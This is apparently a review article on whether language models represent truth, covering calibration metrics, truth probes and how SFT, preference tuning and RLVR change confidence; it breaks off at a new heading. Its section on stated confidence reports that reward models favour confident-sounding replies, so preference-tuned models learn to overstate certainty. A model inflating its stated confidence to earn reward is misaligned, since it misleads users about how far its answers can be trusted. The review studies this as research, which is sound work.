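# Truth probes and calibration in base, preference-tuned and reasoning-trained language models

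## The models compared, the two measurements and the question

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Developers train these models in several stages, and some publish the version each stage produces, called a checkpoint, so researchers can measure what that stage changed. Researchers studying truth in these models have mostly used two measurements. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In a perfectly calibrated model, 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are right. A truth probe is a simple classifier that predicts, from the network's internal activity, whether the statement the network is processing is true. Both measurements bear on whether anything inside a language model represents truth, or only what people tend to say, or some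 other property that usually accompanies both.

### What each training stage rewards

Language models are first pretrained on a vast body of text. At each position, training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that followed. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. On average, the penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which tokens follow such a text. The result is a base model, which continues documents and answers questions only incidentally. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush, then continued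 with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same next-token penalty on different text. Developers collect prompts with replies worth imitating and format them with a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The model is then trained to predict each token of the reply. The penalty does not depend on whether the reply is true, so the reply's accuracy depends on whoever wrote it, often another language model.

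Preference tuning uses judgments of whole replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two replies to a prompt, and developers train a separate reward model to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more probable, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting checkpoint. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but trains the model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Because raters only compare replies, the chosen reply is often not correct, as Lambert stresses. It may only be clearer, safer or less wrong than the other, and sometimes all the replies are wrong.

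Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic checker. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name. If the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, a program extracts the final answer and returns a reward of 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else. For code, the program runs tests. In this basic form, the reward does not depend on the probability the model assigned to its answer or on any confidence it expressed.

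Reasoning-trained models, which write out long working before they answer, are not all trained on the same reward. Some are trained with large-scale RLVR, and others imitate a model that was. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made its small "distilled" R1 models by supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 samples and used no reinforcement learning on them, as Tsatsos notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026). By Lambert's account, the full R1 model went through fine-tuning on reasoning samples, then large-scale RLVR, then more fine-tuning, and finally reinforcement learning that combined checked answers with preference rewards.

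Because each stage builds on the previous one, a difference between two checkpoints is evidence about a stage only if both come from the same pretrained weights. Checkpoints that share pretrained weights form a lineage. The Tülu 3 release includes a lineage that starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The SFT checkpoint was trained from that model, the DPO checkpoint from the SFT checkpoint, and the RLVR checkpoint from the DPO checkpoint. Comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints isolates the preference stage, while comparing a Tülu model with another company's chat model would also pick up differences in pretraining data, design and size.

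It is easy to choose the wrong base model for a comparison because model names can be misleading. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, assembled 21 checkpoints from seven lineages, each with a base, an SFT and a preference-tuned model. One family, InternLM2, includes both internlm2-base-7b and internlm2-7b. The SFT model was trained from internlm2-base-7b. Because internlm2-7b had additional pretraining, using it as the base would also measure the effect of that pretraining. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained from the mathematical base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so it should be compared with that model rather than the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

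Sometimes the model needed for a comparison is not public. *Olmo 3* (2025) points out that the developers of Qwen 3 32B never released its base model. The Olmo 3 project publishes its checkpoints from every stage, including a variant that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, which lets researchers study reinforcement learning without a prior SFT stage.

### Confidence, and three ways to score it

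Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers and is separate from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never helps anyone tell a good answer from a bad one. To measure calibration, a researcher needs a judgment of whether each answer is right and a number for the model's confidence in it, which can come from three places.

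Token confidence is the probability the network assigns to the tokens of its answer. It is clearest when the answer is a single token. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) labeled the options of multiple-choice questions with letters and took the probability of each letter. For open questions, they had the model propose an answer, showed it that answer, and took the probability it assigned to the reply "True", which they call P(True).

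When a question is open-ended, a model splits its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Sampled confidence handles this by sampling repeatedly and grouping answers by meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) draw many answers to the same question, use a second model to reduce each to a short canonical form, and take the share of the largest group as the confidence. If seven answers in ten amount to Paris, the confidence is 0.7. The third readout, stated confidence, is what the model writes when prompted for its confidence, such as "I am 80% sure".

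Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of the answers with confidence 0.9, and 42 of those are right. It gives the other 40 with confidence 0.6, and 24 of those are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, if 60% of the answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 70% of them are right, the gap for that group is 0.2. If the other 40% have a confidence of 0.6 and 60% of them are right, that group has no gap. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

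The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each confidence and its outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Here the score is (42 × 0.1² + 18 × 0.9² + 24 × 0.4² + 16 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.246.

AUROC measures only how confidence ranks the answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. The example has 66 right answers and 34 wrong ones, which make 2,244 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 672 pairs and ties in 1,140, so AUROC is (672 + 570) / 2,244, or 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

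What the measures respond to becomes visible when the answers stay fixed and only the confidences change.

| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as given | 0.12 | 0.246 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 and 0.55, softened | 0.05 | 0.224 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 and 0.6, corrected | 0 | 0.222 | 0.55 |
| 0.66 for every answer | 0 | 0.224 | 0.50 |

The softened row takes the square root of the odds for every answer. Odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75, and 0.6 drops to about 0.55. ECE falls by more than half, but AUROC stays the same because the answers remain in the same order. The last row gives every answer the model's overall accuracy as its confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this method to show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination. ECE is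 perfect, but the confidence does not help identify errors. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, so it is nearly the same for the softened model, which is slightly miscalibrated but slightly informative, and the model that reports a constant.

If a training stage raises ECE but leaves AUROC unchanged, the readout still ranks right answers above wrong ones as well as it did before, and the stage may have changed only the scale of the scores. A fall in AUROC means the ranking itself got worse, which rescaling can't fix.

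ECE depends on how the researcher groups the model's predictions. Kadavath and colleagues used ten groups with equal numbers of predictions, while others divide the confidence scale into ten equal ranges, so figures from different papers are not strictly comparable.

The readout matters even more. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) computed token confidence for answers from five open chat models on four datasets, keeping each answer and its label fixed and varying only the text before the answer. Average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The AUROC of token confidence rose from 0.568 to 0.757, compared with 0.702 for the models' stated confidence, so the choice of prompt determined which readout looked more informative. The shift was weaker in base models, so when base and chat models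 are compared, a difference in sensitivity to the prompt can be mistaken for a difference in confidence.

### Activations, probes and directions

Researchers measure confidence from a model's output, but they apply probes to its internal activations. A typical language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its result to a running list of numbers for that token. The list after a given layer is the activation at that layer. In Llama 3.1 8B it has 4,096 entries, so it can be pictured as a point in 4,096-dimensional space. To build a linear probe, a researcher feeds the model many statements already labelled true or false, saves the activation from one layer at one token (often the last), and fits one weight per entry. The weighted sum of the entries is the probe's score. The weights define a direction in the space, and the score is how far an activation lies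 along it.

The simplest such direction requires no fitting. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used short statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and took activations at the closing punctuation mark. They subtracted the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones to get θ = μ(true) − μ(false). A new statement with activation x gets the score θ · x. Directions of this kind separate true from false for simple factual statements.

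On most truth datasets, the activations carry information that the wording of the sentences does not provide. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether probes merely pick up wording by training classifiers on the words alone, and on these datasets the classifiers did little better than chance.

The difference of means does not always give the best probe. In a toy example, each activation has two entries. The first is a truth signal plus a disturbance from the statement's topic, and the second is the topic disturbance alone. If topics are spread evenly over true and false statements, the two classes differ on average only in the first entry, so the difference of means points along (1, 0). But the direction (1, −1) separates the classes better because subtracting the second entry cancels the disturbance. A good probe can therefore use an entry that is unrelated to truth, and its direction need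 not be the one the model itself uses to distinguish true from false.

### Refitting, transfer and intervention

Papers on probes report three findings that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that a probe works when it is refitted on each checkpoint. For example, a researcher might train one probe on the base model and another on the chat model, and find that both have high accuracy. This shows that both checkpoints contain information that separates the labels. The two probes may still use unrelated directions, or even different properties of the statements, because they are trained independently.

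A transferred probe is trained on one checkpoint and applied unchanged to another. Tsatsos, whose probes detect harmful requests rather than falsehoods, applies the base model's probe to the successor, keeps the base model's scaling of the activations, and uses a probe trained on the successor as the ceiling. If the transferred probe succeeds, the old direction still separates the classes, but the representation may still have changed, because movement at right angles to a probe's weights doesn't affect its score. For example, if the class difference turned by 30° into dimensions where the examples hardly vary, the old probe would keep cos 30°, or 87%, of its separation.

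A probe's failure also needs careful interpretation, because a probe consists of a direction and a threshold, and the threshold can be wrong while the direction still separates true statements from false ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a truth probe on a base model's activations for plain text and then applied it to statements inside a chat template. The scores shifted together, but the direction still worked. In such a case, accuracy at the old threshold may drop although AUROC does not. This is the same distinction as the one between calibration and ranking.

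Researchers can also test a direction by intervention, which means adding it to the activations while the model is running and checking whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark ended their prompts with "This statement is:" and compared the probabilities of TRUE and FALSE. On their scale, 0 means the intervention had no effect, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse. A successful intervention shows that the output is sensitive to that direction, at least in that prompt, whereas a probe alone could be picking up information that the network never uses.

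In practice, the best direction for reading a concept from a model is usually not the best one for pushing the model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a series of directions running from a noise-cancelling reader, like (1, −1) in the toy case, to the plain difference of means. They tested the series on three chat models for truthfulness and sentiment, and kept the pushes comparable by fixing how much each changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for pushing was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for reading. A truth probe's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its direction drives what the model writes. If pushing along that direction has little effect, that is also only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the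 information.

### Truth or what people would say

None of the three findings shows which property the probe detects. People would assert most true statements and reject most false ones. The exceptions are special cases, such as the widespread belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, or a correct result that hardly anyone has heard of. If the labels "true" and "commonly asserted" agree on 97% of the statements in a dataset, a probe that perfectly detects only whether a statement is commonly asserted will score 97% as a truth probe, and testing it on more data of the same sort will not reveal the mistake.

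A probe that seems to detect truth may instead be detecting something correlated with it. Negated statements can help rule out probable wording as the explanation. For example, France is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the sentence false. Common belief is harder to rule out this way, because people also know that Paris is in France. Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed". *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) adds another candidate, what a person mentioned in the text would believe.

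Calibration has the same gap. People write a benchmark's answer key, so a model whose answers given with 70% confidence match the key 70% of the time has shown only that it can predict the key. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that in their set-up a model judges an answer "according to accepted truth in the wider world (i.e. according to humans)". They also noted that a model trained to predict whether it would answer a question correctly might have learned how hard the question is in general, rather than whether it knows the answer itself.

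Comparing checkpoints might help distinguish a feature that tracks truth from one that tracks popular agreement, because the training stages reward different things. Pretraining rewards predicting what people wrote, including their errors, though tracking what is true may well help with that. Preference tuning rewards what raters approve of, including misconceptions they share. RLVR rewards what a checker accepts, even if most people would disagree with it. Each stage would therefore put different pressures on the two features, and a researcher can see how a probe direction or a confidence readout changes across the checkpoints of one lineage.

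The contrast is weaker than it sounds because RLVR runs mostly on mathematics, code and science problems, where wrong answers are seldom widely believed. Misconceptions are common in subjects such as history and health, where checkers are hard to build. Although RLVR rewards correctness most directly, it therefore seldom trains models on the statements that would distinguish a feature tracking truth from one tracking popular opinion.

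## Calibration before and after human-feedback training, 2022 to 2024

Early studies of calibration in question answering usually found that a language model's probabilities needed correcting before they matched its accuracy. But the BIG-bench collaboration, which assembled a large and varied set of test tasks, later found that calibration improved as models grew, and DeepMind's Gopher team got promising calibration results on multiple-choice exam questions. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic followed up the Gopher result by testing different formats for such questions. Their July 2022 paper is the main early source for the claim that base models are well calibrated.

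### Letters, examples and model size

The Anthropic team tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The models were best calibrated when the prompt labelled the options with letters and they had to answer with a letter. They were less well calibrated in BIG-bench's default format, which required them to write out the chosen answer in full. Lettered options keep the model from splitting its probability among different wordings of one answer.

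With this layout, calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it improved further with few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the question. The largest models were well calibrated on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and even on LogiQA, a logic test that was difficult for them. Across the BIG-bench tasks, Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration, so a model could be well calibrated on a task even when it did badly.

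They also found good calibration on TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers include popular misconceptions. Earlier work had found that larger models did worse on this test, but that trend disappeared when the model saw the options before choosing. This is modest evidence that the probabilities reflect more than an answer's popularity, since a model that gave the popular answer high probability would be confidently wrong on many of these questions.

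Both accuracy and calibration fell sharply when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". The 52-billion-parameter model gave the new option too little probability, and neither five nor twenty solved examples fixed this. A model can do well on ordinary multiple choice by comparing a few concrete answers, but "none of the above" requires it to decide whether any of them is good enough, which is closer to what people mean by judging that something is true.

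A true/false format tests that judgment more directly. Kadavath and colleagues took the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer from each BIG-bench question, and had the model label each one separately. The largest model was well calibrated here too, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. But randomly chosen wrong answers are often easy to reject, so this result does not cover wrong answers that most people would give.

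### Predicting its own success

The same team then used the true/false format to have the model judge its own answers, a readout called P(True), on trivia, arithmetic, story completion, math word problems and programming tasks. With no solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding twenty examples improved it a great deal, mainly in calibration and much less in AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, especially on short-answer tasks.

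The second readout, P(IK), for "I know", is predicted from the question alone, whereas P(True) requires a proposed answer. To train it, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the fraction that were correct as the target. They added a small output layer that read the activation at the question's last token, and trained it together with the rest of the network. P(IK) therefore resembles a probe, but it is weaker evidence than a probe of what the base model already represented, because training could also change the activations.

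The 52-billion-parameter model learned to predict whether it would answer trivia questions correctly, and this ability partly carried over to other tasks. The table compares training on trivia alone with training on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and Python programming. Neither training set included GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
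|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score on them was more than four times as high as after training on all four tasks. The ranking carried over to arithmetic much better than the calibration did. On LAMBADA, neither carried over well, and the model gave uniformly low scores.

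P(IK) also rose when the prompt included relevant text. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had trained P(IK) only on questions without such material.

A high P(IK) could just mean that a question is easy for any model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different pretraining data on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only model B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on the others. So P(IK) contains some information specific to the model, but a gap of about six percentage points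 is small, and much of the score probably reflects general difficulty.

### One temperature for the tuned models

Nearly all of this work concerned base models. The team also ran what it called a quick experiment on models it had trained from the same base models, using RLHF to make them helpful and harmless. These models looked badly miscalibrated, which did not surprise the team because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on the outputs that earn the most reward.

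After enough reinforcement learning, the probability a model gives to an answer letter may reflect its policy for answering and no longer its estimate of being right. Suppose the evidence gives answer A an 80% chance of being right and answer B a 20% chance, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. A model that picks A with probability q earns 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) on average, or 0.2 + 0.6q, which is highest when q is 1. The next-token penalty used in pretraining is instead smallest when q is 0.8, if A is the answer in 80% of such texts.

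The repair was simple. A model's raw scores for the options become probabilities through a formula with an adjustable number, the temperature T, which divides the scores first. Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. With two options, the effect is to raise the odds to the power 1/T (the softened example in the previous section, which took square roots, used T = 2). At T = 2.5, a probability of 0.98 changes as follows:

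- The odds are 0.98 / 0.02 = 49.
- The new odds are 49^(1/2.5), or about 4.74.
- The new probability is 4.74 / 5.74, or about 0.83.

A probability of 0.9 becomes 0.71, and 0.5 stays at 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues found that this one setting largely removed the miscalibration on three evaluations.

With two options per question, changing the temperature never reverses the order of two confidences, so it can't restore a lost ranking. If a single temperature makes confidence match accuracy again across the scale, the tuned model's probabilities must still have separated likely answers from unlikely ones, and RLHF had mostly made those probabilities more extreme. With four options this is only approximately true. Changing the temperature preserves the order of the options within a question, and therefore accuracy, but it can change which of two questions has the higher confidence, depending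 on how each one's remaining probability is spread over the other options.

Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix. A year later, He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, tried the same fix on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat, Meta's chat model. A temperature of 2.5 for every task was a strong baseline, but the best temperature varied widely from task to task. Fitting a temperature to five labeled examples per task was unreliable, and on one task it made calibration worse.

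A better method was to fit the temperature so that the chat model's probabilities came as close as possible to the base model's on the same few questions. It was the only method compared that improved calibration on all seven tasks. Five right-or-wrong labels contain little information about accuracy, while the base model supplies a full probability distribution for each question. The method requires access to the base model and helps only where that model is well calibrated.

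### The two GPT-4 plots

The best-known evidence that tuning hurts calibration came from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI published calibration plots on a subset of MMLU for the model before and after post-training. The pretrained model's points lay close to the diagonal, with a printed ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the printed ECE was 0.074.

The two plots differ strikingly, but they can't show which kind of training was responsible. OpenAI's post-training included supervised examples as well as RLHF, and OpenAI published no plot for an intermediate checkpoint. It also didn't disclose which MMLU questions it used, the details of the training, or whether changing the temperature would have corrected the calibration in the second plot.

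The ECE values are also hard to compare with those from other work. OpenAI plotted the model's confidence in all four letters for every question, whereas most researchers calculate ECE from the top choice alone. For example, a model that always gives its top letter 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, and is right 87% of the time, has an ECE of 0.10 on its top choices. The other three letters have an average gap of only 0.033, so including them lowers the ECE to 0.05. If OpenAI's printed figures cover all four letters, as its plots do, both would be larger by the usual method.

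OpenAI tested GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model chooses the true answer over a tempting false one. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but post-training improved it greatly. GPT-4 could then reject the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. OpenAI had not checked whether the post-training data contained TruthfulQA questions, so some of the gain may be spurious. Still, the same post-training made the model's probabilities less reliable on exam questions and apparently made it better at rejecting things people commonly say, so a loss of calibration is poor evidence that a model has become worse at telling true from false.

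### Which stage does the damage

Open models let outside researchers run the comparison themselves. He and colleagues tested Llama and Llama 2 base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters against their tuned counterparts, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, on seven multiple-choice tasks. Every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base model. This was true even of the larger tuned models, which were about as accurate as their base models. Human feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Vicuna's developers made it by fine-tuning Llama on conversations that users had shared, with no preference stage.

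He and colleagues traced part of the problem to the way a token's probability mixes two things. One is which option the model favors, and the other is whether it will reply with a letter at all:

p(letter) = p(letter, given that the reply starts with a letter) × p(the reply starts with a letter)

The base models looked underconfident without solved examples because raw token confidence also depends on how likely a model is to start its reply with a letter. If a base model gives B a probability of 0.7 among the letters, but has only a 0.2 chance of starting with a letter, its raw token confidence for B is 0.14. Five examples showed the base models the expected format, and their confidence then matched their accuracy well. The tuned models already tended to reply with a letter, but they were overconfident with or without examples.

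In principle, training could teach the format without changing the model's confidence in its answers. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter Llama on a small task, deciding whether two questions were duplicates. In one version, the training loss covered only the opening parenthesis before the answer letter, and in another it covered only the letter. On MMLU without solved examples, the model trained on the parenthesis had about the same accuracy, confidence and ECE as the base model with examples, while the model trained on the letter was overconfident. This is one of the few experiments from the period that changed a single ingredient of training. The method works only because the parenthesis is format and the letter is content, and nobody knows how to separate the two in an open-ended reply.

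Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tracked calibration through both pretraining and tuning. For pretraining they used Pythia, a family of open base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and many saved checkpoints. Calibration generally improved with model size and longer training. On MMLU, though, all the Pythia models scored only slightly above chance, and the larger ones had lower ECE because they were less confident.

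Zhu and colleagues compared the effects of tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on two sets of instructions and responses, cut to the same size. Alpaca, which a GPT model had generated from 175 seed tasks, harmed calibration more than OpenAssistant, which volunteers had written. The researchers suspected that Alpaca's repetitiveness caused the difference. On MMLU, one pass through the OpenAssistant data improved calibration, perhaps because the model got better at following the question format, but further passes made it worse. Tuning did much less damage with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

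They then applied reinforcement learning to the Alpaca-tuned model. Calibration did not get significantly worse, and they concluded that RLHF has little effect on calibration in a model already tuned on instructions. That conclusion is too strong, because they ran the reinforcement learning with LoRA, which had barely affected calibration in their own fine-tuning runs, and started from a model that was already poorly calibrated. The preferences also came from GPT-4's rankings, so the experiment used no direct human feedback.

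By the end of 2024, studies had shown that tuned models were usually overconfident on multiple-choice questions, but not which training stage was mainly responsible. Few developers had released a base, an SFT and a preference-tuned checkpoint from the same lineage. Later work has found the same general pattern, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, and has attributed more of the overconfidence to preference training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found significant overconfidence in a Llama 3.1 model after DPO, and *Know When You’re Wrong* (2026) found that SFT improved calibration in a small Qwen model while DPO and reinforcement learning made its confidence less reliable.

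### Stated confidence and what reward models prefer

All these comparisons used the probability of a token, usually an answer letter. Someone chatting with a model never sees that probability but can ask the model how sure it is. In 2023, researchers tried this with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on trivia, science questions and TruthfulQA. The models' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, often with about half the ECE. He et al. cited this result alongside another from the same year, in which confidence based on repeated samples generally did better than stated confidence.

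These findings are compatible with the GPT-4 plots because they compare different readouts of a tuned model, while the plots compare one readout before and after tuning. A model can write "80%" after an answer to which it assigned a probability of 0.98, and the written figure may well be closer to its accuracy. Testing whether tuning makes stated confidence worse requires checkpoints from before and after tuning.

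*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared two models before and after preference tuning. One was a Llama 3 8B model, tested after SFT and again after RLHF, and the other was a Tülu 2 model, tested before and after DPO. Each model answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The SFT models used a fairly wide range of scores. After preference tuning, both gave mostly high ones.

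The researchers suspected the reward model, so they tested how stated confidence affected its ratings. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one response in each pair is labeled as better, and added a line giving a high confidence score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3). They then compared the ratings for copies of the same response that differed only in this score.

When ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, compared identical copies of a response labeled as worse, it preferred the copy with a high confidence score over the one with a low score in 2,598 of 2,972 comparisons (87%). Without confidence scores, it preferred the worse response to the better one in only 8% of pairs. This rose to 59% when the worse response had a high score and the better one a low score. The DPO model tested, which can also serve as a reward model, had a milder form of the same bias,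 preferring the high-confidence copy of the worse response 59% of the time. "Worse" in RewardBench does not always mean factually wrong, but rewarding confidence in good and bad responses alike gives a model an obvious incentive to sound sure.

It is less certain whether ordinary RLHF turns that incentive into worse calibration. Leng and colleagues write that standard training with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, degraded calibration relative to SFT, but their results are mixed. They compared SFT and PPO versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on six datasets, with and without written reasoning. The PPO version had higher ECE in 11 of the 24 comparisons and lower ECE in 13. For Llama 3, it had lower ECE in 9 of 12.

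The explanation is that accuracy changed as well. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE and accuracy together recovers the average confidence. On GSM8K with written reasoning, Llama 3's accuracy rose from 0.548 after SFT to 0.739 after PPO, while its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. The sums are 0.985 and 0.996. The model became slightly more confident and much more accurate, so the gap shrank. The same sum rises in all 24 comparisons, which supports the claim that PPO raises stated confidence, though not the claim that it generally worsens ECE. (If a model is underconfident at some levels, the sum overstates its average confidence.)

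The reward model's bias also had little opportunity to affect ordinary PPO, because the training prompts did not ask for confidence scores. In another run, Leng and colleagues added such a request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same kind of reward model. For Llama 3 on CommonsenseQA without written reasoning, ECE was 0.222, compared with 0.173 after ordinary PPO. AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.58, so the confidence scores barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. This is better evidence for their explanation than the comparison with SFT, since the two PPO runs differ mainly in whether the reward model scored statements of confidence.

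They also tried to correct the bias. One method removes the confidence score from the response, obtains a reward r for what remains, and compares it with a running average m of recent rewards. If c is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the model receives

r + 2(r − m)(c − 0.5)

High confidence therefore raises the reward when the response is better than average and lowers it when the response is worse. On the same CommonsenseQA test, the correction reduced ECE from 0.173 to 0.046. AUROC was 0.582 after ordinary PPO and 0.584 after the correction, so the model's stated confidence was much better calibrated but no better at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

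## Truth directions and the first doubts about them, 2022 to 2024

Training can make a model sound too sure or repeat common errors, so its output is a poor guide to anything the network has computed about the truth. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups tried to read truth from the activations instead, using probes. The probes worked well on statements like those in their training data, but researchers have disagreed about which property of those statements the probes detect.

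### A probe trained without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted a method that would still work where people can't judge the answers, so they used no true/false labels. They relied on the logical constraint that the answer to a clear yes/no question can't be both yes and no.

For each question they wrote a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and saved the model's activation for each version. The two versions differ in their last word and in which of them is true. To remove the first difference, the researchers subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No". They then fitted a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

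(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second part, the confidence term, penalizes pairs in which neither probability is near zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Two values of 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and two values of 0.9 give 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. Burns and colleagues named the method contrast-consistent search (CCS). The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so they measured accuracy under both interpretations and kept the more accurate one.

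They tested six models, none of them chat models, on ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, inference, story completion and question answering. One model, T0, had already been trained on nine of the datasets, so they left it out of the averages. The table gives accuracy in percent for the other five. "Prompting" means taking the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability, after an adjustment so that each answer is chosen half the time. The last column shows a probe trained with labels.

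| Model | Training | Prompting | CCS | Labeled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Base model | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | General text-to-text model | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | Fine-tuned on question answering | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| RoBERTa | Fine-tuned on inference | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | Fine-tuned on inference | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| Average | | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

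CCS beat prompting by four points on average. But on GPT-J, the only model here with the same basic design as today's chat models, it reached only 61.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. The labeled probe reached 78.1% on GPT-J, so the model's activations contained much more information about the answers than CCS recovered.

Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models were unaffected. UnifiedQA's accuracy under prompting fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the model's encoder, the part that reads the input, rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The encoder therefore seemed to hold correct answers that the model didn't give. But a prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unusual prompt rather than from imitating false answers.

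### Alice's opinion

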